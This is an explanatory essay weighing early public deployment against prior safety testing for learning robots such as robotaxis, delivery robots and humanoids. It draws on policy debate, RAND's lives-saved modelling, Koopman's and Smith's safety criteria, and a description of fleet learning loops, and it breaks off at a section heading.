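# Learning robots in public spaces: deploying early to learn, or proving safety first

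## Learning robots in public spaces and the two positions on them

Suppose a firm has a delivery robot that works well in its laboratory, and it asks a city for permission to start running the robot on the pavement immediately. City officials can agree if the firm monitors the robot and fixes faults as they appear, or they can refuse until the robot passes tests that somebody outside the firm trusts. Developers, regulators and policy writers have argued over this choice for more than a decade, mostly about driverless cars and recently also about delivery robots and humanoids. The choice is harder for robots that learn than it was for older machines, because running them in public exposes strangers to their faults but also supplies data that could help fix those faults.

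### What a learning robot is, and what makes a space public

A learning robot is a physical machine whose behaviour comes largely from models trained on data, and changes as more data arrives. The term is narrower than "robot", which *Make Room for Robots*, a 2026 essay by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, defines as any embodied machine that can "sense, decide, and act in shared environments". That definition follows the International Organization for Standardization and includes many machines that never learn. Because no engineer wrote a rule for each thing a learning robot does, a safety inspector cannot check it rule by rule and has to judge it largely by how it behaves.

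Three terms describe when the learning happens. A frozen model does not change between software releases. In fleet learning, a company collects data from many deployed robots, retrains a central model and sends the new version to all of them. In online learning, a robot changes its own model while it operates. Testers of a frozen model can at least examine the software that will run in public until the next release. They lack that assurance with online learning, because the model can change after they test it.

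Moe and Andrews sort cities into four layers: private interiors, semipublic places such as malls, campuses and underground platforms, public rights-of-way (streets and pavements), and the airspace above. The dispute is mostly about semipublic places and rights-of-way, because pedestrians there have not agreed to be around a robot, unlike a patient who chooses to use a robotic exoskeleton, usually with a doctor's advice. MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, hosted a workshop on the subject in September 2025 for officials, companies and standards bodies. It described the people around public-facing robots as having neither opted in nor received any training. Live deployment means operating a robot among such people, while staged testing happens in conditions the tester arranges, such as a laboratory, a closed track or a simulator.

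### Three kinds of machine, late 2026

Driverless cars are the furthest along. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 American metropolitan areas with Waymo service. In California alone, the cars completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in September, or some 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so ride counts understate how often cyclists and pedestrians encounter the cars. Other countries also have driverless taxis. Uber and the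 Chinese company Baidu launched a service in Dubai in 2026, according to *Uber and Baidu launch driverless Apollo Go robotaxis in Dubai* (Disrupts).

Pavement delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries. Starship Technologies, the largest operator, reports in *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) that it has more than 3,000 of them at around 300 locations in eight countries, and that it passed 10 million deliveries in April. Its American rival Serve had spread to 44 cities in 14 states by the end of March, according to *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026). Serve Robotics (2026) reported more than 2,000 robots deployed, but an average of only 792 made deliveries on a given day in the second quarter, a figure that includes indoor robots such as those it runs in hospitals. An accident rate based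 on the deployed fleet would therefore be less than half the rate for robots actually at work.

Humanoids, robots with arms and a roughly human build, are selling quickly, though few seem to work among strangers yet. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Another research firm, SAG, put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, mainly in controlled environments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may classify the same robots differently. For example, a robot rented to dance at a shop opening could count as "entertainment" or "commercial". By Counterpoint's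 figures, roughly 4,000 of the humanoids were shipped for jobs such as guiding visitors or serving in shops, and not all of those are necessarily in use. Most are in China. American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026).

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Engineers use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. The scale runs from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. The arguments about learning robots concern the middle levels.

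| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Watches the road constantly and takes over at any moment, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails | Nothing; the driver's seat can be empty |

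A Waymo taxi is at Level 4. Tesla's supervised driving software can also take a car across a city, but it is at Level 2 because a human in the driver's seat is responsible for catching its mistakes.

The scale records who has to deal with trouble, not how safe the system is, so a bad Level 4 system is still at Level 4. The developer assigns the level, not an outside examiner. SAE wrote the scale for road vehicles, so Starship Technologies is borrowing the label when it describes its pavement robots as operating at Level 4 "without active human supervision". A Level 4 system can also have remote staff who respond to its queries. Waymo's cars, for example, send such staff requests for confirmation in uncertain situations.

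The "set conditions" in the table are called the system's operational design domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. One robot's domain might be dry pavements in four named neighbourhoods, in daylight, at walking pace. Any claim about safety holds only inside the domain, and a good result in a mild, flat suburb is little evidence of safety in a snowy city. The domain is also the main thing a cautious operator can adjust, so a firm that wants to deploy early can start with a very small one.

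### Where the two positions got their names

Permissionless iteration means deploying a robot without prior approval, under light supervision, and fixing faults as they appear. The name adapts "permissionless innovation", which internet engineers used for the freedom to put a new service online without asking a network's owner. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the idea a general doctrine of technology policy. *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (Thierer, 2014) applied the doctrine to robots, in response to the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal agency to deal with them. Thierer wrote that innovators should count as "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough analysis of costs and benefits shows a clear need for restraints in advance. The word "iteration" adds to the developer's request for freedom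 to start a promise to make repairs after each failure.

Precautionary testing requires a robot to pass laboratory, track or simulator tests before it works among the public. Its name comes from the precautionary principle of environmental policy, which grew out of West German law in the 1970s and entered the Rio Declaration of 1992. The most quoted version is the Wingspread Statement, which scholars and activists drafted in Wisconsin in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the burden of proof belongs with whoever proposes the activity.

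Thierer quotes the first part of that statement in a later essay, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), but his own summary of the principle is much stricter. He says it holds back an innovation until its creators can prove that it will cause no theoretical harm. Hardly any robot could meet that standard, and the Wingspread wording does not require it. A city that wants a delivery robot to stop reliably for a child on a test track is asking for much less.

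Thierer accepts the most extreme precautionary controls where the likely harm is, for example, catastrophic, irreversible or "directly threatening to life and limb". He has autonomous weapons in mind, and thinks most AI products are nothing like them. But a two-tonne car at 60 kilometres an hour also threatens life and limb, while a 40-kilogram wheeled robot at walking pace would mostly cause minor injuries. Somebody could therefore accept Thierer's test and still want driverless cars to be proven safe before deployment, while allowing the small robots out earlier.

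Very roughly, supporters of early deployment argue that operating robots in public reveals faults no tester would have imagined, while those who want safety proven first argue that strangers should not suffer the consequences of finding those faults.

### Most people stand somewhere between

Thierer notes that there are many hybrids between the two positions, and it is hard to find anyone who acts wholly on either. Moe and Andrews report that Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes, while Chicago has run a pilot in 14 neighbourhoods and Los Angeles has written detailed rules on speed, weight, accessibility signs and data sharing. The bans are close to the precautionary position but do not quite fit it, because precautionary testing implies a test that a good robot could pass and a flat ban does not include one.

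Companies also mix the two positions. Starship began on American university campuses in 2018 and announced in June 2026 that it would leave them for city grocery delivery. King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that it is moving 1,200 robots. In a statement quoted in RTIH's *Starship Technologies pulls delivery robots from US campuses*, the company called the campuses "closed, controlled environments" that gave it data "no lab could provide". This staged approach, from easier places to harder ones, seems sensible. But "controlled" is a generous description, because campuses are semipublic and students who had ordered nothing still had to walk around the robots. Most of what happened there was therefore live deployment in an easier setting.

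Participants in the MassRobotics workshop also took a position between the two. They favoured registration of robots, baseline safety expectations that specify outcomes and leave the design to the maker, and standard incident reports with limited "black box" data. A robot would have to meet the baseline before it was deployed, and everyone would learn from what it did afterwards.

### Who checks, and when

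Prior approval requires a developer to submit evidence to an authority, which decides whether the robot may operate. Later liability lets the robot operate first. If it hurts someone, the injured person can sue, and a regulator may be able to order a recall. The prospect of paying for harm is supposed to make the developer careful from the start. In a 2022 essay, Thierer prefers remedies after the event, including lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law. These remedies depend on the victim being able to show what went wrong, which for a learning robot may mean getting logs that only the company has. Prior approval and later liability can coexist, since a permit does not usually protect its holder from being sued.

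Countries also differ in who decides that a product meets the rules. The United States uses self-certification for its federal vehicle safety standards, which means the maker declares that a vehicle complies and the regulator checks afterwards. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags, and do not examine how well software drives. European countries use type approval, so an authority must approve a design before anyone may sell or use it. Germany also requires a permit for driverless operation. *Einride and Lidl deploy first cab-less Level 4 truck on German roads*, a Disrupts article that drew on Einride's announcement, reports that the German motor transport authority has granted one for a Level 4 lorry with no cab, which the Swedish company runs for the supermarket chain Lidl.

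American rules on driverless cars vary in how much proof of safety they require, so America cannot simply be called permissionless and Europe precautionary. California requires permits for driverless cars regardless of what the maker has certified to the federal government. Moe and Andrews describe a further proposal in California for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside experts can audit a safety case and challenge its weak points. New York City, by contrast, asks companies that want to test driverless cars to certify that they follow "industry best practices", and asks for little else.

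### What evidence could decide it

Some of the disagreement is about consent and fairness, and no measurement will settle that part. A lot of it is about facts, however.

Testing robots before deployment protects people to the extent that the results predict how the robots will behave in public. If scores on the test track are unrelated to behaviour in the street, testing delays good robots and lets bad ones through.

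Crash rates measure harm directly. Automated cars are naturally compared with human drivers on similar roads, and the usual criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that the automated system causes no more harm overall than the humans it replaces. Serious crashes are rare, so a small fleet can drive for a long time without providing much evidence of whether it meets this criterion. The right comparison for a pavement robot is less obvious, because the robot might replace a courier on foot, a bicycle, or a car delivering the same meal.

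Individual incidents can expose a fault that nobody had listed, but they give little indication of how common it is. By mid-April 2026 more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, and Moe and Andrews report that over a quarter of them also submitted incident reports. Those reports show what kinds of trouble people have had, but estimating a rate would also require the number of trips and some idea of who bothers to write in.

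Permissionless iteration depends most on whether faults stay fixed. If a robot blocks a wheelchair user in March, the case for deploying early holds only if the developer finds out, changes the software across the fleet, and sees fewer blocked wheelchairs per thousand trips by the summer. Starship Technologies says its 22 million kilometres of operation feed "a continuous learning loop" that improves safety. Its announcement doesn't give fault rates from before and after any change, which a doubtful city official would need.

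## The arguments for deploying early and for proving safety first

Supporters of early deployment claim that some hazards appear only when a robot is in use, that the robot needs experience among the public to get better at handling them, and that every year of delay lets existing harms continue. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The claims apply much better to cars than to delivery robots or humanoids.

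### Trial and error

Most of the theory comes from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist. A few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, attacked the demand for a guarantee against mistakes before anyone tries a new technology. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and engineers fix them with experience, so allowing fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected. He distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, from resilience, the capacity to recover from unforeseen harm. He wanted a balance between the two, with precautions against only the most likely or most dangerous harms.

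His 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which Short (1990) reviewed at length in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, made this into a general theory. Wildavsky argued that the same objects bring both safety and harm, so banning a risky product also removes whatever safety it would have brought. He therefore judged policies by "net benefit", not "no harm". He also held that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts may take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

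That exception covers much of robotics. A child will sometimes run into the road, and a wheelchair user will sometimes meet a delivery robot on a narrow pavement. Engineers can stage both events on a test track, so by Wildavsky's own rule a developer should deal with them in advance. The rule favours learning in use for problems that nobody could foresee or yet knows how to fix.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that resilience depends on large reserves of knowledge, wealth, communication and organisational capacity that people can use on unexpected problems. A start-up with a single engineer reading incident reports has very limited reserves of this kind, so it is poorly placed to learn by trial and error on a busy street.

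Adam Thierer builds on Wildavsky in his case for permissionless innovation. In an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he argues that precautionary rules can be not only too broad but also too narrow, because regulators cannot write a rule against a failure nobody has imagined. He also says such rules slow the process by which firms learn from mistakes, improve their designs and cut costs.

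A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell an unforeseeable hazard from a neglected one. Traffic signals failed across part of the city, and Waymo's cars sent remote staff more requests for help at the dark junctions than the staff could handle, so the cars added to the gridlock. Waymo explained that it had designed for individual signals failing and had not considered a somewhat wider failure. The incident is weaker evidence for Thierer than it first appears, because a federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this problem a year earlier, as Smith (2026) told senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was the committee's vice-chair. Live deployment did force Waymo to deal with the fault, but the company could have found it before the power cut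 by reading the committee's report.

### What a delay costs

The claim about existing harms is strongest for cars, because human drivers kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, which Thierer wrote with Andrea O'Sullivan, cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The model estimates that a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars would lead to 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25% delay to 112,400. Thierer and O'Sullivan compare this with the slow American approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, which they say caused up to 15,000 deaths. Deaths from a late drug are harder to see than deaths from a bad one, because nobody can name the people it would have saved. These estimates assume that the delayed product works, so they can't help an official decide whether a particular car is ready.

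The best-known calculation comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared three policies, which would release automated cars to consumers when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model behind the comparison. A user supplies assumptions about:

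- how much people would drive if automated cars never arrived, and how safe ordinary cars would become
- when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and whether they make people travel more
- how safe automated cars are at first, how safe they become, and whether older ones can receive upgrades

The model then estimates deaths for each year with and without automated cars. If total travel stays the same, the core of the arithmetic is:

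lives saved in a year = deaths under human driving × share of miles that automated cars drive × fraction by which they are safer

If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, half of all miles are automated and automated cars are 10% safer than human drivers, automation would save 2,000 lives a year. Kalra and Groves stress that their model calculates the consequences of a user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

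They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of them in detail.

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

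The researchers link improvement to miles driven, since driving software learns largely from encountering varied roads, weather and situations. Small test fleets with safety drivers accumulate miles slowly, so wide use should speed up the learning. But in these two scenarios, early release brings nearly perfect cars only five years sooner. Much of the difference in lives saved probably comes from people starting to use the cars twenty years earlier, so that more people already use them when the software becomes very good.

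The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all scenarios over 15 years, and in every scenario over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports a gain of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The passages it quotes from the RAND study give higher figures: hundreds of thousands in the short term and, in many cases, more than half a million in the long term. Waiting saved about as many lives only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

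The result holds in every scenario largely because of the model's assumptions. If a car is safer than the driver it replaces and keeps getting safer, each additional car saves lives on average, unless it also makes people drive much more. The model is mainly useful for estimating how large the gain would be.

Even the most permissive of the three policies requires a car that is already safer than the average driver, so the study does not support releasing a worse one so that it can learn. Groves told Medical Xpress (2017) that developers could make cars safer than the average driver with their existing methods, but that near-perfection might be extremely hard to achieve without widespread deployment. Under this approach, a car would have to pass a safety test before learning in use, but Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to conduct such a test.

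RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the study. Anyone can try less favourable inputs in the model, which is more reassuring than RAND's statement.

Another objection is that road deaths can be reduced without driverless cars. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the Senate that driving in the United States is twice as deadly per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that neither country has a vast fleet of automated vehicles. He blames American deaths on general carelessness about road safety, not on caution about automation. Supporters of early deployment can reply that American governments have known about the other remedies for years and have mostly not used them, so in practice people will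 keep dying while deployment is delayed.

That reply does not apply to the smaller machines. A delivery robot may save few lives unless it replaces a car trip, and a humanoid greeting customers in a shop replaces almost nothing dangerous. Delaying these machines costs money, is less convenient and perhaps means learning less, but it would be hard to show that the delay causes many deaths.

### When waiting saves more lives

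An invented example shows which assumptions the answer depends on. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars drive half of all miles from the day they are released. Human drivers would cause 500 deaths a year over those miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 50 lives a year, cars that are 90% safer would save 450, and cars that are 20% more dangerous would cause 100 more deaths a year. The government can release the cars now, or wait ten years until private testing has made them 90% safer. The table shows the lives saved over 20 years.

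| What happens after early release | Release now | Wait ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars start 10% safer, and public driving makes them 90% safer after 5 years | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Cars start 10% safer, and take 10 years to improve either way | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Cars start 20% worse, and public driving makes them 90% safer after 5 years | 6,250 | 4,500 |
| Cars start 20% worse, and take 10 years to improve either way | 3,500 | 4,500 |
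| Cars start 10% safer, but after 2 years a terrible crash leads to a 12-year ban, and they return 90% safer | 2,800 | 4,500 |

If the cars are already safer than people, early release is the better choice even if public driving teaches them nothing. If they are less safe, the case for early release depends on how quickly they learn from it. Fast learning would eventually save many times more lives than were lost early on, at least in total, but without it 1,000 people would die with no later benefit. A developer who wants to release a robot that is less safe than people therefore needs good evidence that deployment will improve it faster than testing would. A promise to monitor the robot is not evidence of this.

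In the waiting scenario, a crash could also lead to the ban in the last row, but this is less likely because cars that are 90% safer would be involved in far fewer deaths. Kalra said that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between just above average and nearly perfect.

### Bystanders who did not agree

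Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice leaves open who should bear the harm. Short objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but treated their distribution lightly. Short wrote that the prospect of "often nebulous benefits" is unlikely to calm people who may be hurt by other people's errors. A company's test driver knowingly accepts the risk and is paid for the job, but a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk, is not paid, and may never ride in the car.

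Supporters can answer that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, including new ones. Kalra asked whether to allow automated cars on the road when they drive like teenagers or wait until they drive as well as professionals.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, explains why comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is misleading. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Real 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers, most become much safer within a few years, and older drivers often compensate for their mistakes. Most of that protection is lost when every car drives like the same immature driver. Regulators might also have no grounds for a recall, because recalls deal with specific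 defects and this driver would be mediocre at everything.

Consent could also be collective. Legislatures decided to license teenage drivers, and a city can similarly decide to admit robots. Smith defends the power of states and cities to restrict automated cars on roughly these grounds. He would advise a community against banning them, but thinks the option of a ban makes people more willing to discuss alternatives.

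Both sides' favourite analogy is the drug trial. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, posted in December 2025, presents two versions of it. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times pointed out that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and argued that driverless cars should be expanded quickly for the same reason. An author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* argued that a drug trial with as many deaths as the trials of automated vehicles would have stopped for an investigation. He added that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

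Several readers correctly replied that this misdescribes trials. Patients do die during cancer trials, and the main question is whether more die with the new drug than without it. But the neurosurgeon's version has problems too. Trials that stop early for benefit normally assign patients at random and fix their stopping rules beforehand, whereas a driverless taxi company chooses its own streets and weather, and researchers have to build a comparison group afterwards. A drug also keeps the same formula throughout its trial, while a learning robot's software changes. And trial participants have agreed to take part and hope to benefit themselves. The analogy therefore supports comparing deaths fairly, as supporters of deployment want, but also asking permission, which is much harder to arrange on a public road.

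Some harms also cannot be put right afterwards. Smith (2014), in *Developing Danger*, defined danger as a situation in which a technological failure would imperil other people's physical safety "substantially, irreversibly, and noncompensably". A delivery robot that scratches a parked car falls outside that definition, because the car's owner can be paid for the repair. A self-driving car that kills a child falls within it, because a later software update can protect only other children. Thierer's exception for threats to life and limb covers similar cases. Supporters of early deployment can fairly reply that a death caused by a drunk driver is just as permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only where the robot would add to such deaths or shift them onto people who were safer before.

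### Who gains from speed, and what becomes hard to reverse

A company that deploys first can win customers, investors and data, while other people bear part of the cost. Smith says that local governments already subsidise automated driving, since city officials share maps of schools and information about emergencies, and firefighters and police wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars. Wildavsky's theory requires firms to make the effort to learn from their errors, but Short thought that doing so often did not serve their short-term interests. Widen and Koopman (2023) warned in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* that a "myopic Robber Baron business philosophy" could destroy trust in the cars before there was time to show their worth.

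The lawsuits and recalls that Thierer prefers should restrain companies better when the harm is a crash than when it is a slow industrial disease of the kind Short had in mind, whose victims may not know for decades what made them ill. They work less well against the backlash that worried Kalra. If one careless firm's crash leads a state to ban all driverless cars, its careful competitors lose their business too, and they would have difficulty suing for that loss. Firms that expect to be careful therefore have a selfish reason to want a minimum standard for everyone.

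Another worry is that deployment may be hard to reverse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, buildings and habits depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1910 could have listed the private car's effects on cities, and most cities could not remove it now.

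The dilemma counts against both positions. It makes early deployment look risky, because a city could come to depend on robots before it understands them. But it also implies that testing before release will miss the effects that only wide use produces, so a city could still come to depend on robots it doesn't understand, even if they passed every test. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct.

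Early deployment is easier to reverse for some robots than for others. Software is easy to change, and an operator that owns its whole fleet can take it off the streets in a day. Cars that consumers have bought are harder to withdraw. Smith points out that vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast both the safety standards they met when new and the companies that made them. RAND's scenarios were about consumer sales, while today's driverless taxis belong to fleets, so early deployment is easier to reverse now than in those scenarios. It could become harder to reverse if cities close bus routes because the taxis are cheap.

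Rules are hard to reverse as well. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. A demanding test that a legislature sets for robots today may still be in force after the machines it was written for are obsolete. This is a better argument for giving a test an expiry date than for having no test.

### Whether a better average is enough

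Koopman thinks a positive risk balance, meaning no more harm overall than human drivers cause, is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous overnight and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, struck by cars speeding through red lights. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that a good average can hide what he calls a risk hot spot, a pattern of harm with a common feature, and that hardly anyone would call the result a success.

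His other example is closer to what a city might face. Passengers in driverless taxis become perfectly safe, while the danger to pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022. Tripling that gives about 22,600, but total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%. People who can afford the taxis benefit, but more people on foot die. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an earlier argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin that fewer deaths overall might be unacceptable if more cyclists died.

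Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of a single score, so that a strong result on one cannot make up for failing another. The car must be no worse than human drivers on average, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional would, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to. It must never behave in a way that would get a person's licence taken away. He adds that automated driving should not raise deaths per head of population by drawing people away from buses and trains, which are safer. Once a car meets all these requirements, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement.

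Each extra requirement can delay deployment, though, and RAND's arithmetic applies to that delay too. A car that halves total deaths but breaks one of Koopman's rules would still save thousands of people a year. Koopman accepts this tradeoff fairly openly, writing that acceptance may begin with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other requirements. Much of his case is a prediction that the public will reject cars with visible hot spots, however safe they are on average. If he is right, ignoring the hot spots would lead to the ban in the invented example, and more people would die in the end. If the public would tolerate such cars, he has to rely on the claim that it is unfair to make passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk, a claim that many people would accept anyway.

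A rule against shifting risk is also hard to apply. If analysts divide the victims into enough groups, some group will look worse off by chance, so the rule needs a list of groups set in advance and enough data on each one. Companies prefer the overall comparison partly because it is easier to make. Waymo told the Senate in February 2026 that its cars had ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same distance in the same conditions (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*). A gap that large, if it holds up, leaves less room for hidden harm to pedestrians but doesn't rule it out.

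### Judging the company

Smith would put less weight on the machine and more on the company behind it. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) suggested asking whether that company deserves trust, instead of whether the public trusts the technology. In his 2026 testimony he called the trustworthiness of the companies the best proxy for the safety of their vehicles. He regards the company as the driver, because it acts through both its software and its remote staff. Establishing a system's safety directly takes millions of miles of real driving, and a regulator has to decide before those miles have been driven, but it can examine the company's conduct straight away.

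Smith says a trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it believes this is reasonably safe, and why anyone should believe it. It sells only what it thinks is safe, admits its limits, and puts things right when it fails. He gives two examples of the opposite. After a crash in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise showed regulators a video of another driver hitting a pedestrian, but left out that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver assistance system, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car.

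Waymo is harder to judge. Smith credited it with publicly explaining what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. But after the Cruise crash he had assumed that every company would give its cars some way to detect a person underneath, and Waymo's cars later killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested they lacked one. He also told the Senate that it is not enough for a company to keep saying it had an issue and has now fixed it. At the same hearing, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged recent incidents and said the company had "already incorporated many changes" to its software, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. Waymo would have to give details of those changes for his statement to be more than the kind of assurance Smith criticised.

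An honest firm can still build a dangerous robot. A new firm has no record to judge, and a rich one can hire people to write an impressive safety philosophy. Smith's partial answer is that regulators should demand credible data about failures as well as successes, and that a company should keep updating its safety case. "Safety is a marriage, not a wedding", he told the senators, and no single test or approval can establish it. He therefore disagrees both with those who think a robot that has passed its tests needs no further scrutiny and with those who would let a company start first and earn trust later. His proxy is probably most useful for screening out firms that hide their failures, since a regulator who cannot believe a company's data cannot learn from its deployment.

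## How robots learn from deployment

When a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair user, its developer has to complete several steps before the rest of the fleet behaves better, and a fault can go undetected at each step. Recent experiments show that robots can improve a great deal from their own experience, but they gained nearly all of that experience in conditions that researchers had arranged.

### The fleet learning loop

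Suppose a pavement robot stops in a narrow gap and a wheelchair user has to turn back. A developer that uses fleet learning would respond roughly as follows.

1. The robot logs its camera images, its movements and anything remote staff did. Storage and privacy rules limit what it keeps, and its cameras may not have covered the person it blocked.
2. Engineers or software select the trips worth studying. Trips where staff intervened are easy to find, but the robot may have recorded this one as a success, because the meal arrived.
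3. People or software label what happened, or turn it into a numerical reward. A label that records only whether the robot delivered the meal leaves out the wheelchair user.
4. The developer retrains the central model on the selected data. The new model may lose abilities that the old one had.
5. Engineers test the new model on recordings of past cases and in simulation. These tests mostly cover failures that somebody has already noticed, and people in a recording cannot react to a robot that now moves differently.
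6. The new model runs silently on working robots, which engineers call shadow running. It receives the same images as the old model and computes what it would do, while the old model keeps control. Engineers then study the disagreements. They cannot see what the new model's choices would have led to, and they find nothing where both models make the same mistake.
7. The developer releases the new model, ideally to a few robots first. A rare fault may not show up until the whole fleet has it.

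Some researchers are working on the selection step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, presents monitors that detect failures as they begin, without needing examples of past failures. They check whether a robot's successive plans contradict each other and whether its task is still progressing. They would probably detect a robot that keeps changing its plan in front of a wheelchair, but might miss one that waits in the wrong place without changing its plan. Another method in the dissertation traces a success or failure back to the training examples that most influenced it, so that engineers can remove bad ones.

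The simplest way to retrain a robot is to have it copy its successful attempts and ignore the rest. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that this could make a general-purpose robot model worse at other tasks. Methods that also trained a critic, a second model that estimates how good each action is, avoided this problem and improved performance on tasks outside the training set. The improvement grew as the training tasks became more varied. A developer who retrains a robot only on encounters with wheelchairs might therefore improve how it handles them but make it worse at something else.

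### Frozen models and models that change during operation

Commercial driverless cars appear to use fleet learning with frozen models. Tesla sends its driving software to owners in numbered releases, and Waymo responds to faults by updating the software across its fleet. These practices don't rule out some learning on board between releases, but it would be surprising if a company let each car change how it drives. Starship Technologies' "continuous learning loop" could describe either fleet learning or learning on each robot.

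Developers of robot arms have published more about how they train them. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method from the American company Physical Intelligence. The company's engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model, send it back to work and repeat. They say they update in batches for convenience, not safety, and consider continuous updating a promising next step.

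Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated their model much faster in *Learning while Deploying*. Sixteen two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot sent their experience to a central computer, which returned a new version of the model after every 50 training steps. No robot changed its own model, but such frequent updates leave almost no time to test a version before the robots use it. For a safety inspector, the time between versions probably matters more than where the training takes place.

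Most robots that learn while operating are research machines. Their developers want them to work in forests or disaster areas, where a robot may have no connection to a central computer and nobody can describe the terrain in advance.

### Learning from human corrections

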